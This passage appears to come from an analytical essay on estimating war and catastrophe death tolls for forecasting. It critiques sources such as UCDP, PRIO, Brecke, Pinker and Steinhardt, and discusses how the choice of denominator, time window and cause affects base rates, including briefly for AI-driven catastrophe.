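Checking names can also lower a death toll by removing duplicates and false reports. The usual figure for the Bosnian war was once about 200,000 deaths. *Estimating War Deaths* (Spagat, Mack and colleagues, 2009) reports that detailed investigations using every available source later halved that figure.

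Two independent Russian outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, use similar reasoning to estimate Russian losses in Ukraine. Mediazona, BBC News Russian and a team of volunteers keep a list of soldiers' deaths confirmed by name, which had reached 217,808 by May 2026. Journalists compare the list with Russia's public registry of inheritance cases to find how likely a dead soldier of a given age and social group is to have a case. They then use that probability to convert the number of cases into deaths. The estimate therefore includes soldiers who never appear in the registry because they left nothing to inherit.

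Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) applies this method to male Russian citizens aged 18 to 59 who died between the start of the full-scale invasion and the end of 2025. Its total combines about 261,000 ordinary cases with about 90,000 men whom courts declared dead or missing, often without a body, or whose deaths officials registered at least 180 days late.

The estimate for late cases is less certain. It is based on the 52,000 late-registered inheritance cases above the normal number, scaled up at the usual rate. Court records provide a check. Applications to declare people dead or missing exceeded the pre-war level by 86,500 in 2024 and 2025. Removing every application that might be a duplicate leaves 61,800, which would lower the overall toll to about 323,000. But the late cases run only to mid-2025, so the total is more likely to rise than fall.

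No single multiplier would correct UCDP's counts even within this one war, because their ratio to estimates of Russian military deaths changes from year to year. Meduza's *Three years of death* (2025) estimated that nearly 100,000 Russian soldiers died in 2024, while warning that the most recent figures were the least precise. UCDP's first count for that year was 76,000, including both armies and civilians. For 2022, Meduza estimated about 20,000 Russian military deaths, and UCDP recorded more than 81,500 deaths in all. Subtracting Meduza's estimate from UCDP's total leaves over 60,000 deaths among Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, more than Ukraine's official military toll for almost three years.

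The 2025 count is easier to compare with other sources. Bartlett reports that UCDP's 94,700 deaths included 77,700 on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side. If the dead on the two sides were mainly soldiers, about 3,000 other deaths remain. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) reports 2,514 verified civilian deaths and 12,142 civilians injured.

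### Surveys and excess deaths

In a household survey, researchers interview a sample of families about relatives who have died and scale the answers up to the whole population. They can learn of deaths that no journalist or official recorded. But the sample usually contains few war deaths, dangerous areas are hard to sample properly, and if everyone in a family died, no one is left to report the deaths.

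Estimates from two surveys in Iraq differ by a factor of four. A study in the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated 601,000 violent deaths in the 39 months after the American-led invasion of 2003, while the UN-funded Iraq Family Health Survey put the figure at 151,000. Definitions cannot explain the gap, because both surveys were designed to measure violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues conclude that the two estimates cannot both be right, and they list many critics of the higher one.

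Indirect deaths bring a further difficulty. A person shot in battle clearly died because of the war, but someone who caught malaria during it might have died anyway. Researchers therefore calculate excess deaths by comparing the death rate during the war with the rate they would expect without it:

excess deaths = (wartime death rate − expected death rate) × population × years

Nobody can observe the expected death rate during a war, and a small change in it can greatly change the estimated toll. In a country of 50 million people, raising the expected rate by 2 deaths per 1,000 people a year lowers the estimate by 100,000 deaths a year, or a million over a decade.

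Estimates for the Democratic Republic of Congo changed by even more. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used five surveys to estimate 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007. Researchers at the Human Security Report Project argued that the first two surveys were too flawed to use. The last three gave an estimate of 2.83 million for their period, but the researchers thought the death rate expected without the war had been set too low. Using a higher rate reduced that estimate by more than two-thirds. Spagat and colleagues, two of whom worked on the project, recount this criticism favourably.

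The critics' smaller number covers only the period of the last three surveys, so the whole war could still have killed a million people or more. But it shows that whether Congo passes that threshold may depend on an assumption about peacetime mortality rather than on anything observed during the war.

### The dispute over violent deaths

Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou (2008), in *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia*, used surveys to test whether event counts missed most violent deaths. The surveys were World Health Organization health surveys from 2002 and 2003. In 45 countries, interviewers asked one adult per household about siblings who had died and, if a sibling had died of injuries, whether the injuries were due to war. The researchers chose the 13 countries where respondents reported more than five deaths from war injuries in at least one ten-year period.

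The researchers calculated what share of all reported deaths came from war and applied that share to the UN's estimate of total deaths in each country. Because families with many deaths have fewer survivors to interview, they gave those survivors more weight. If two of six siblings were still alive, each received a weight of three.

This produced an estimate of 5.4 million violent war deaths between 1955 and 2002, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.7 million. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on only 797 reported war deaths. Respondents in Vietnam reported 290 deaths, from which the researchers estimated a total of 3.8 million there, or about 13,000 deaths for each one reported.

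Obermeyer and colleagues found that their survey estimates were on average three times as high as PRIO's figures for battle deaths. For Bangladesh, the surveys gave 269,000 deaths and PRIO 58,000. They then used the relationship between the two sets of figures to adjust PRIO's worldwide numbers, which raised the estimate of average annual deaths for 1985–94 from 137,000 to 378,000. They concluded that war kills far more people than previously thought and that no evidence showed a recent decline in war deaths.

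Spagat and colleagues rejected both conclusions. They pointed out that the factor of three was an average of thirteen countries' ratios. Georgia, with a ratio of 12 and 0.6% of the deaths, counted as much as Vietnam, with a ratio of 1.8 and 71% of the deaths. Dividing the surveys' total deaths by PRIO's total gives 1.9. In five of the countries, PRIO's figure was higher than the survey's. The choice of countries may also have raised the ratio, because countries where the surveys found few war deaths were left out of the comparison.

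They also objected that the two sources counted different things. The surveys included any injury that a respondent attributed to war, while PRIO counted battle deaths in conflicts involving a government, which left out massacres of civilians and fighting between non-state groups. Between 2002 and 2006, such deaths equalled about 55% of deaths in state-based conflict. If that proportion held for the whole period, PRIO's total would rise from 2.8 to 4.3 million, and the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

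The disagreement about the trend came down to a single number in the adjustment formula:

estimated war deaths = 27,380 + 1.81 × PRIO's figure

Multiplying every figure by 1.81 would not change the shape of the trend, so any change in shape comes from adding 27,380. That number was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it implies that a conflict with a few hundred recorded battle deaths killed nearly 30,000 people. The adjusted series also ended in 1994, so it missed a sharp fall in battle deaths over the next eight years.

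Spagat and colleagues have much the better argument about the trend. Their criticism of the factor of three is also convincing, but the ratio of 1.2 is no more reliable. They admit that no one knows how many deaths PRIO's definition excluded in earlier decades, and nothing like the Rwandan genocide happened between 2002 and 2006. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that surveys can estimate violent deaths decades later, although with wide margins of error.

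If the surveys are right, a forecast of all violent deaths that starts from PRIO's battle deaths will be too low by a factor of about 1.9, whatever explains the gap between the two totals. The explanation matters for a forecast of battle deaths alone, because most of that correction would then be a mistake.

### When soldiers survive their wounds

Better medicine is another reason to be careful with trends in battle deaths. Fazal (2014), in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, argues that modern wars kill fewer people partly because more of the wounded survive. Vaccination and better sanitation mean that soldiers are healthier before they are wounded. Helmets and body armour protect the head and torso, helicopters get the wounded to hospital quickly, and tourniquets, antibiotics and anaesthetics save many who would once have died. Historically, about three soldiers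 were wounded for each one killed, but for countries such as the United States the ratio is now closer to ten to one.

A rise in the number of wounded per death affects any database that uses a fixed number of deaths as its threshold. At three wounded per death, a war with 1,000 battle deaths has 4,000 casualties. At ten to one, a war with 4,000 casualties has only about 360 deaths, so COW would not list it. War could therefore seem to be getting rarer even if wars of the same size were just as common. Fazal's longer article, *Dead Wrong?*, supports the argument with original data on wounded-to-killed ratios, medical research and interviews with doctors. It concludes that the decline of war is probably less dramatic than some scholars have argued.

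Fazal was questioning the finding of *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) that this risk fell significantly after World War II. A commenter on Fazal's post doubted that medicine could explain so large a fall, especially in civil wars and while the world's population was doubling. Fazal had already acknowledged that poorer countries, where most civil wars take place, have benefited less from medical advances, though vaccination and aid organisations have brought some improvement there.

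Better medicine probably explains at most part of the decline in battle deaths. Going from three to ten wounded per death would cut deaths by a factor of 2.75 for the same number of casualties, and few armies have seen that full improvement. Medicine also changes gradually, whereas Spagat and colleagues report that battle deaths in 2002 were 22% of their 1994 level.

The war in Ukraine raises doubts about how widely the ten-to-one ratio applies. If nearly all the surviving casualties in CSIS's figures were wounded, Russia had about 2.7 wounded for each soldier killed and Ukraine between 2.6 and 5. These rough estimates are much closer to the historical ratio than to the recent American one. The gains in survival may depend on evacuating the wounded safely, which the United States could usually do in its recent wars.

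Estimates of how often wars start should allow for recent wars that fell below the threshold because medical care improved and more of the wounded lived. Those survivors should not be added to estimates of deaths, although a war in which hospitals and evacuation fail could be deadlier than recent Western experience suggests.

### Totals that change after publication

UCDP's yearly revisions can be large. In 2025, UCDP estimated that organised violence killed nearly 160,000 people in 2024. A year later, Bartlett gave the 2024 figure as 187,000 and PRIO gave it as 188,000, about 17% above the earlier estimate.

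Massacres of civilians, which UCDP counts as one-sided violence, account for very little of the increase. Deaths in this category rose from 13,900 in the first release to 14,200 in The Times Kuwait's *PRIO report says nearly 245,000 people killed in global conflicts during 2025*. UCDP also added no conflicts for 2024. Its version history lists two removals for that year, both in Somalia, which explains why the count of conflicts fell from 61 to 59.

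Nearly all the additional deaths were in state-based conflicts that UCDP had already listed. *The Peace That Never Came*, an analysis on a personal website, gives 128,439 battle deaths for 2024 from the 2025 edition of the data. Rustad writes that the 2024 figure is now above the 153,000 recorded for 2025. The estimate of battle deaths for 2024 therefore rose by at least 24,500, out of a total increase of 27,000 to 28,000.

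Ukraine probably accounts for much of this. Meduza's *The deadliest year yet* (2025) reports that new inheritance records showed Russian losses may have approached 3,000 a week in late 2024, and that courts had begun declaring missing soldiers dead. ACLED, another conflict database, added 15,000 deaths to its Ukraine data in a single update in September 2024.

However, deaths in Ukraine cannot easily explain the whole revision. UCDP's researchers say that Russian losses rose in 2025 while Ukrainian losses stayed fairly stable, so the revised toll for Ukraine in 2024 should be below the 94,700 deaths of 2025. UCDP's first estimate for 2024 was 76,000, so the revision should have added at most about 19,000 deaths there. At least 5,000 of the added deaths must then have come from other wars.

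Estimates for earlier years have changed even more. Davies, Pettersson and Öberg (2023), in *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states*, put deaths in 2022 at 237,000, including more than 101,000 in the war in Tigray, northern Ethiopia. The next year's edition raised the 2022 total to 310,000. The 2023 article gave 120,000 deaths for 2021, but Rustad now puts that year's battle deaths alone above 153,000.

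The Times Kuwait also names 2021, rather than 2022, as the only year besides 1994 that was deadlier than 2025, and links it to the war in Tigray. Either the newspaper has the wrong year or UCDP has moved many Tigray deaths from 2022 to 2021. Such a revision could change the number of years above a threshold, even if the war's total stayed the same.

Forecasters should therefore expect the latest year's figure to rise in later editions of the data, and specify which edition will settle a question. The question "Did organised violence kill more than 175,000 people in 2024?" would have resolved "no" in 2025 and "yes" in 2026.

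### Which wars killed a million people?

Forecasts of catastrophe commonly use a threshold of one million deaths, and the choice of estimate determines which past wars meet it. The table gives low and high figures for seven conflicts. Those for Bosnia and Cambodia come from a comparison of published estimates that Vesco and colleagues cite. The lower figure for Vietnam is PRIO's battle-death total, calculated from the ratio that Spagat and colleagues give.

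| Conflict | Lower figure | Higher figure | More than one million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War II | 17 million battle deaths | 66 million deaths in all | Yes |
| Vietnam, 1955–2002 | about 2.1 million battle deaths | 3.8 million violent deaths | Yes |
| Cambodia, 1970s | 75,000 excess deaths | 2.2 million excess deaths | Depends on the estimate |
| DR Congo, 1998–2007 | under 0.9 million excess deaths (last three surveys only) | 5.4 million excess deaths | Depends on the estimate |
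| Iraq, first 39 months | 151,000 violent deaths | 601,000 violent deaths | No |
| Russia and Ukraine, from 2022 | 425,000 military deaths | 465,000 military deaths | No |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 25,000 excess deaths | 329,000 excess deaths | No |

The "no" for Iraq and Ukraine applies only to direct deaths, since neither row includes people who died of disease or lack of care. The Rwandan genocide, with about 800,000 deaths, is also just below the threshold.

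Of the listed conflicts since 1945, only Vietnam passes the threshold on both its lower and higher figures, while Cambodia and Congo pass only on their higher ones. If the list were complete, there would be either one or three such wars in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. Assuming a Poisson process, the chance of at least one in a decade would be 12% or 31%. A real base rate would need a complete list, including the Korean War, but disagreements over death tolls like those for Cambodia and Congo would still affect it.

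A death threshold is much harder to reach in a single year than over a whole war. Samotsvety's forecasters asked about a million direct deaths in one year. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that violent deaths across all 13 countries they studied averaged 205,000 a year in 1965–74, the worst decade. The war in Vietnam thus killed well over a million people without coming close to a million a year. Even the highest estimate for Congo averages about 600,000 a year, mostly indirect deaths, which would not have counted in Samotsvety's question.

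Indirect deaths matter especially for AI harms that would work through infrastructure, food or disease. If an AI-enabled attack shut down a country's electricity for months, people would die because water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment stopped working, and few of those deaths would count as battle deaths in UCDP's data. A base rate taken from battle deaths would therefore leave out most of the harm forecasters were trying to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues note that where health systems are weak, violent deaths can be a small fraction of a war's excess deaths.

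Excess-death estimates are the better starting point for such forecasts, but they are poor at detecting smaller disasters. In the country of 50 million people described earlier, an error of 2 per 1,000 in the expected death rate could make the estimate too low or too high by 100,000 deaths a year. A forecast question about indirect deaths therefore needs to state whose estimate counts, what death rate it assumes for a year without the attack, and how long to wait for the surveys.

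## Death tolls compiled over centuries: population shares, time windows and causes

Conflict databases cover too few years to contain many of the largest wars. Even COW's lists, which go back to 1816, include very few wars comparable to the two world wars. Some researchers have therefore compiled death tolls from written histories that go back six centuries or more. The longer record contains more catastrophes, but the tolls are much less reliable. The rate a forecaster calculates from this record also depends on how the compiler treats population growth, events that last for decades, and deaths from famine and disease.

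### Brecke's catalogue and the missing wars

The yearly deaths in Vasco Grilo's extinction estimates come from the Conflict Catalog, which the political scientist Peter Brecke compiled. It lists 3,708 conflicts since 1400, according to DataHub's *war and peace*. According to Our World in Data's *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), Brecke includes political disputes between organised groups, or between an organised group and civilians, that kill at least 32 people in a year. His tolls count both soldiers and civilians who died from fighting, disease or starvation. One entry can therefore include battle deaths and deaths from one-sided violence, which UCDP would count separately, as well as indirect deaths, which UCDP would leave out.

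Brecke started the catalogue in 1400 because the evidence for much of the world is far worse before then. It remains poor for centuries afterwards, especially outside Europe. Brecke calls the catalogue unfinished and says he could "easily believe" that material he already holds would expand it by 20% or more. *Conflict Events Worldwide Since 1468BC*, which introduces another long-run dataset, describes the same bias in conflict data generally, with much fuller sources for recent wars and wars involving Western countries. It argues that this is no reason to leave out a war in medieval India.

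Many of the conflicts Brecke lists have no known death toll. Our World in Data gives each of them 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion, so a war that killed 50,000 people could add only 32 to the total. Our World in Data also spreads the deaths in a long war evenly over its duration, which makes the worst years look less deadly than they were.

Grilo asked Brecke what share of all conflict deaths the catalogue records. Brecke put it at 3% to 5% in 1400, 10% to 25% in the 1700s and 90% by 1900, but warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Dividing the recorded deaths by these shares gives a total 20 to 33 times the recorded number in 1400, but only 1.1 times in 1900.

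The correction moves the years with the highest share of humanity killed from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. That result is doubtful. The missing deaths probably come mostly from conflicts outside Europe that the catalogue omits or lists without a toll, but multiplying every recorded death by the same factor assigns many of them to one of the better-documented European wars. The corrected total for the century might be about right even if the figures for its worst years are much too high, and those years matter most for estimating the risk of extreme wars.

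### Pinker's list and the An Lushan revolt

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over history. One of the book's tables lists 21 of the worst things people have done to each other, using tolls that draw on the work of Matthew White, a compiler of atrocity statistics. The list includes wars, slave trades, famines and the regimes of Stalin and Mao. Pinker ranked the events by deaths, then ranked them again after adjusting for population:

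adjusted deaths = deaths × (world population in the mid-20th century ÷ world population at the time)

World War II ranks first by number of deaths, with 55 million, but ninth when deaths are adjusted for population. The An Lushan revolt in eighth-century China moves from fourth to first, and *Ranking Historic Atrocities* (2016) reproduces its adjusted toll of 429 million deaths. The top eight events on the adjusted list all began before the twentieth century.

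The evidence for the death toll that ranks the revolt first is very weak. A Chinese census recorded 52.9 million people in 755, and another recorded 16.9 million in 764, the year after the revolt ended. The figure of 36 million deaths is the difference between the two. Treating it as a death toll means assuming that everyone missing from the second census had died, but the revolt had also wrecked the system for counting people. Several northern provinces, with about a quarter of the empire's population, no longer paid it taxes, and officials left untaxed groups off the registers. The historian Hans Bielenstein wrote in 1947 that only a "comically naive belief" in the armies' bloodthirst could lead anyone to accept a loss on that scale.

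Pinker acknowledged that the figure of 36 million deaths was controversial, and White later reduced it to 13 million. The share of humanity killed also depends on a guess at the world population. Pinker's adjustment implies a population of about 210 million, of which 36 million is 17%. White's lower toll and a population of 282 million give 4.6%. A newspaper account of White's book, quoted in *Human brutality timeline* (2011), gives about 6%.

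With 36 million deaths, the revolt would have killed more than a tenth of humanity in under a decade, even using the larger population estimate, but with 13 million it would fall far short of that share. White's errors also affect other analyses that use his tolls. For example, Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* uses White's hundred deadliest events to calculate death rates for each century. Agreement between such analyses is weak evidence if they rely on the same tolls.

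Pinker's adjustment also ignores how long an event lasted. The Middle Eastern slave trade ranks third, with 19 million deaths between the seventh and nineteenth centuries. That period spans many generations, so dividing all the deaths by the population at a single date greatly overstates the risk to any one generation.

### How the denominator changes the ranking

The table below compares five wars using figures from *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The draft includes several versions of a list of historical disasters. Each yearly figure is the total divided by the length of the war, and ranks are in brackets.

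| War | Deaths | Share of world population | Deaths per year | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World War II, 1939–45 | 70 million (1) | 3.1% (3) | 11.7 million (1) | 0.51% (2) |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1405 | 41 million (2) | 9.3% (1) | 0.2 million (5) | 0.05% (5) |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 28 million (3) | 2.2% (4) | 2.0 million (3) | 0.16% (4) |
| World War I, 1914–18 | 20 million (4) | 1.1% (5) | 5.0 million (2) | 0.27% (3) |
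| An Lushan revolt, 755–763 | 13 million (5) | 4.6% (2) | 1.6 million (4) | 0.58% (1) |

Of the five events, the Mongol conquests killed the largest share of humanity but the smallest share per year, because this dating treats two centuries of campaigns as one event. The An Lushan revolt has the fewest deaths but the highest share per year, narrowly ahead of World War II. The Chinese censuses are too unreliable for that narrow lead to mean much.

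A forecaster should choose the column that matches the question. If the question is whether a war will kill a tenth of humanity, the relevant measure is the share of world population killed. If the question is about a million deaths in one year, as Samotsvety's was, deaths per year are more useful, though an average doesn't show how many people died in the worst year.

### Does a smaller share mean less violence?

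Pinker divides deaths by population to measure the risk to an individual. If a village of 100 people loses ten in a raid, each villager's risk of dying was 10%. If a country of 100 million loses a million people, the toll is far higher, but each person's risk was 1%. Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* reports that Pinker calculated an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year in 27 recent stateless societies. The rate for states was at most about half that, even for countries that fought in both world wars.

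The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt challenged this comparison in 2017. In a passage quoted by the blog Vridar (2019), they object that rates per 100,000 people are "blind to actual population sizes". They compared yearly war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without a state, 19 countries that fought in World War I and 22 that fought in World War II. Larger human societies, with or without states, lost more people but a smaller share of their populations. Falk attributed this to "safety in numbers", because a single attack can kill much of a small group, while most people in a large country are far from the fighting. A small society could therefore have a high death rate because it was vulnerable rather than because its members were unusually violent.

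Pinker replied, according to Scientific American, that geography explains many of the differences better than population does. The Soviet Union lost far more people than India in World War II because Germany invaded it, while India was thousands of miles from the main fronts. Pinker also noted that eight of the stateless societies had yearly death rates of about 4% to 8%, according to Science News. The highest rates for countries were about 2.5% in World War I and 1.5% in World War II.

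Those rates for the world wars include only military deaths, so they understate the danger to the countries' whole populations. Total deaths in World War II were about four times battle deaths, so counting everyone would roughly quadruple the average rate. That would greatly narrow the gap between small societies and states at war, though it might not eliminate it.

Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, tried to measure how deaths grow with population. For 65 cases of countries fighting in the world wars, they estimated:

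deaths = 0.29 × population^0.82

An exponent of 1 would mean that deaths rise in proportion to population. With an exponent of 0.82, a country with ten times as many people has about 6.6 times as many deaths, so the share of its population killed is about two-thirds as large. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.03, so a proportional increase is also consistent with the data. Oka and colleagues also found no significant relationship between population and deaths in 47 cases from smaller American and British wars. A country's total population is a poor predictor of how many soldiers it will send on a minor expedition.

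The study also found that, across 430 conflicts, deaths grew faster than the number of people fighting, with an exponent of 1.18. This surprised the researchers, who had expected large armies to have more support staff away from the fighting. They thought the most likely reason was that wars between or within large states also kill many civilians by destroying public services. In the Biafran war, about 150,000 people fought but around a million died, mostly from hunger and disease.

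After accounting for size, Oka and colleagues found that conflicts in small societies were not significantly more or less deadly than those in modern states. But they had data on only 21 conflicts in small societies, and the results varied widely, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The data on small societies also came from times of war, so they are a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary year.

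Pinker is right that population shares are the better measure of personal risk, but Falk and Hildebolt are also right that a lower share does not prove a society is more peaceful. Forecasters who define catastrophe as the death of a given percentage of humanity have to use shares, but they also need to decide how to scale past death tolls to a larger population.

The choice of how to scale deaths with population can matter more than any correction to the tolls. If deaths rise in proportion to world population, a repeat of the An Lushan revolt would kill 4.6% of people today, or about 380 million. If they rise with population to the power of 0.82, it would kill about 210 million, or 2.5%. If wars do not get larger as the population grows, it would kill 13 million, or 0.16%. The middle figure is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from comparing countries in the same two wars,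 not different centuries.

### Steinhardt's catalogue of catastrophes

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of the draft, uses population shares for a starting estimate of the risk from AI. It combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divides each event's deaths by the world's population when the event began. Steinhardt also considered technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

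The analysis uses two lists. The looser one has 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The strict one has 17 events that each lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. The draft includes the full strict list.

| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
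| Qin wars of unification | 230–221 BC | 2 million | 1.0% | War |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% | Epidemic |
| An Lushan revolt | 755–763 | 13 million | 4.6% | War |
| Great Famine | 1315–17 | 8 million | 1.7% | Famine |
| Chinese famine | 1333–37 | 6 million | 1.3% | Famine |
| Black Death | 1346–53 | 122 million | 27.2% | Epidemic |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | 6 million | 1.3% | Epidemic |
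| Cocoliztli epidemic | 1545–48 | 9 million | 1.7% | Epidemic |
| Deccan famine | 1630–32 | 7 million | 1.4% | Famine |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–73 | 10 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Chalisa famine | 1783–84 | 11 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Doji bara famine | 1789–93 | 11 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–79 | 17 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–11 | 22 million | 1.3% | Famine |
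| World War I | 1914–18 | 20 million | 1.1% | War |
| Spanish flu | 1918–20 | 41 million | 2.2% | Epidemic |
| World War II | 1939–45 | 70 million | 3.1% | War |

The published post counts five wars and four epidemics among the 17, but the list has four wars and five epidemics. Steinhardt probably swapped the two numbers, which doesn't affect the total or the headline rate.

Eleven of these events began after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year. No disaster since 1500 has killed at least 10% of humanity, so the rate for disasters that large is extrapolated from smaller ones. Steinhardt found that the chance of an event was roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity killed. Events that kill ten times as large a share should therefore be a tenth as common, which gives 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

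The events since 1500 fit that rule poorly. Half of the events above 1% should also be above 2%, but only two of the eleven are, World War II and the Spanish flu. If the rule were right, chance would produce so few only about 3% of the time. The evidence for disasters above 10% comes from two much older epidemics, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Two events in about 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, half of Steinhardt's estimate. What We Owe the Future's *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023) reviews the evidence on both epidemics and notes that sources on past catastrophes vary in reliability. If the Plague of Justinian killed less than 10% of humanity, only the Black Death would remain, and the rate would be about 0.05% a year.

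Steinhardt then adds a personal estimate of 10% for AI, for a total of about 15% over 25 years. He argues that AI resembles past causes of mass death because it can copy itself and adapt quickly, as pathogens do, and might coordinate in large groups, as armies do. It could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. He acknowledges that no earlier technology has directly caused a disaster on this scale, and that AI might help to prevent famines. The comparison gives reasons to go above the historical rate, but the extra 10%, which is two-thirds of the total, is a judgement and can't be calculated from the list.

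### The ten-year limit and a rate for war alone

Only two of the eleven events since 1500 are wars. A forecaster who wants a rate for AI-enabled conflict should start from about 0.4% a year instead of the 2% for disasters of every kind. That rate also depends on how long a war may last and on small differences in death tolls.

Steinhardt describes the strict list as events that killed 1% of humanity within a decade, but the rule removes any event that lasted ten years or more. This excludes the Taiping Rebellion, which killed 28 million people over 14 years. If those deaths were spread evenly, ten years of the war would have killed about 20 million people, or 1.6% of humanity. Notes in Steinhardt's draft also include a guess that the worst five years of the Mongol conquests killed 1.5% to 2%. Counting deaths in the worst decade of each war would match the description better.

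An earlier list in the draft, which has no time limit, includes three more wars since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity: the fall of the Ming dynasty (1618–83), the Thirty Years' War and the Taiping Rebellion. World War I barely qualifies with 20 million deaths. The earlier list gives it 18 million, or 0.99% of humanity, which is just below the threshold.

The table shows how much these choices matter. The rates cover about 525 years, and the last column uses the Poisson formula.

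| Events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity | Number | Rate per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, under ten years | 11 | 2.1% | 41% |
| Wars and epidemics, under ten years | 5 | 1.0% | 21% |
| Wars, under ten years | 2 | 0.4% | 9% |
| Wars, under ten years, with 18 million deaths in World War I | 1 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Wars, under ten years, plus the Taiping Rebellion | 3 | 0.6% | 13% |
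| Wars of any length | 5 | 1.0% | 21% |

Depending on the rule, the chance of such a war over 25 years ranges from 5% to 21%. Including the colonisation of the Americas would raise the top of the range to 25%. The earlier list classes it as a war that began in 1492, but most of the victims died of disease.

No war since 1500 has killed a tenth of humanity, however long it lasted. Applying Steinhardt's rule to the two short wars puts the chance of such a war at about 0.04% a year, or 1% over 25 years, compared with 5% for all causes. The war estimate is little more than a guess, because it relies on two wars and a rule that fits the recent events badly.

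All of these rates also assume that death tolls grow with population. One percent of humanity is now about 83 million people. Steinhardt's list puts World War II deaths at 70 million, which would be 0.84% of humanity today and would not qualify. None of the eleven events since 1500 killed 83 million people, so a forecaster who thinks the size of wars depends on weapons and alliances rather than world population has no precedent for such an event in that period.

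### Missing events and the choice of period

The strict list has no events between 763 and 1315. It is very unlikely that none occurred, given that the list has three between 1315 and 1353. It has six events in the 1,730 years before 1500, or about one every three centuries, compared with two a century since. Steinhardt attributes much of the increase to better records, because recorded famines also increase, although better technology should have made famines less common.

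Starting in 1500 avoids the worst gaps, but records from the 1500s are still much less complete than those from the 1900s. If the list misses events after 1500, the true rate is above 2%. Starting in 1850 would leave five events in about 175 years, or 2.9% a year. Two of the five are world wars, so the rate for war alone would rise to 1.1%, three times the rate since 1500. But this shorter period begins just before an unusually bad century.

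The list has no events after 1945. On the looser list, the first half of the twentieth century had five major wars and nine famines, while the second half had one of each. Determining whether the decline in large wars reflects a lasting change requires statistical tests.

Steinhardt also raises the possibility that calendar years are the wrong denominator. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the first century and 1900. If catastrophes came at a steady rate per doubling, the two periods should have about the same number. The strict list has twelve for the earlier period and four for the later one, even though the earlier records are worse. The annual rate isn't steady either, rising from about 0.6% before 1900 to 3% afterwards. Missing early events could explain that rise, but counting them would make the fall per doubling steeper.

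Counting the Taiping Rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine, has almost no effect on the rates. Both entries cover more than ten years, so neither is on the strict list, and removing one reduces the looser list since 1500 from 51 events to 50. Whether famine deaths count as war deaths has a larger effect on the estimated size of the war. The draft's earlier list gives 28 million deaths (2.2% of humanity) for the rebellion, and 60 million (4.7%) for the rebellion together with drought and famine up to 1873.

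### Famines and killing by governments

Steinhardt leaves out genocides because many happened during wars whose tolls already include the victims. The omission probably removes nothing from the strict list. The Rwandan genocide killed 800,000 people, less than 0.02% of humanity, and even the highest estimate for Cambodia in the 1970s, 2.2 million, is below 0.1%.

The omission makes the list unsuitable for estimating how often governments kill their own people on a large scale. The list includes Holocaust victims in its total for World War II, but if a government killed as many people in peacetime, the list would omit the deaths unless they came from famine or forced labour.

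Other compilations count different kinds of deaths. Brecke's catalogue includes political killings of civilians by an organised group and starvation caused by a conflict, but it does not clearly cover famines that a government caused in peacetime. Pinker's list includes such famines, along with slave trades and purges. It counts 17 million deaths in nineteenth-century British India, mostly from famines it describes as preventable. Steinhardt's list treats the Indian famine of the 1870s as part of a wider famine that also affected China and Brazil, without assigning blame.

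These decisions affect a large part of the twentieth-century toll. Pinker's list has six events that fall entirely within that century, with 142 million deaths in total. Four are wars (the two world wars and the Russian and Chinese civil wars), which account for 82 million. The other 60 million, or 42%, died under Stalin and Mao, and famine caused most of the deaths under Mao. Counting only wars would therefore exclude more deaths than the list attributes to World War II.

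The charity evaluator GiveWell makes a similar calculation for the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao. Together they killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the whole century, which is comparable to the worst national homicide rates today. The two regimes account for 46% of those deaths by Pinker's tolls, and without them the rate would be about 27 per 100,000.

A small difference in the death toll of the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–61 can also affect the rate of catastrophe. The earlier list in Steinhardt's draft gives the famine 29 million deaths, just under 1% of humanity. Another million would bring it to 1%, making it the twelfth such event since 1500 and the only one since World War II. A higher toll is quite possible, given Pinker's figure of 40 million for Mao's rule. The event would still count as a famine rather than a war, so the rate for war alone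 would stay the same.

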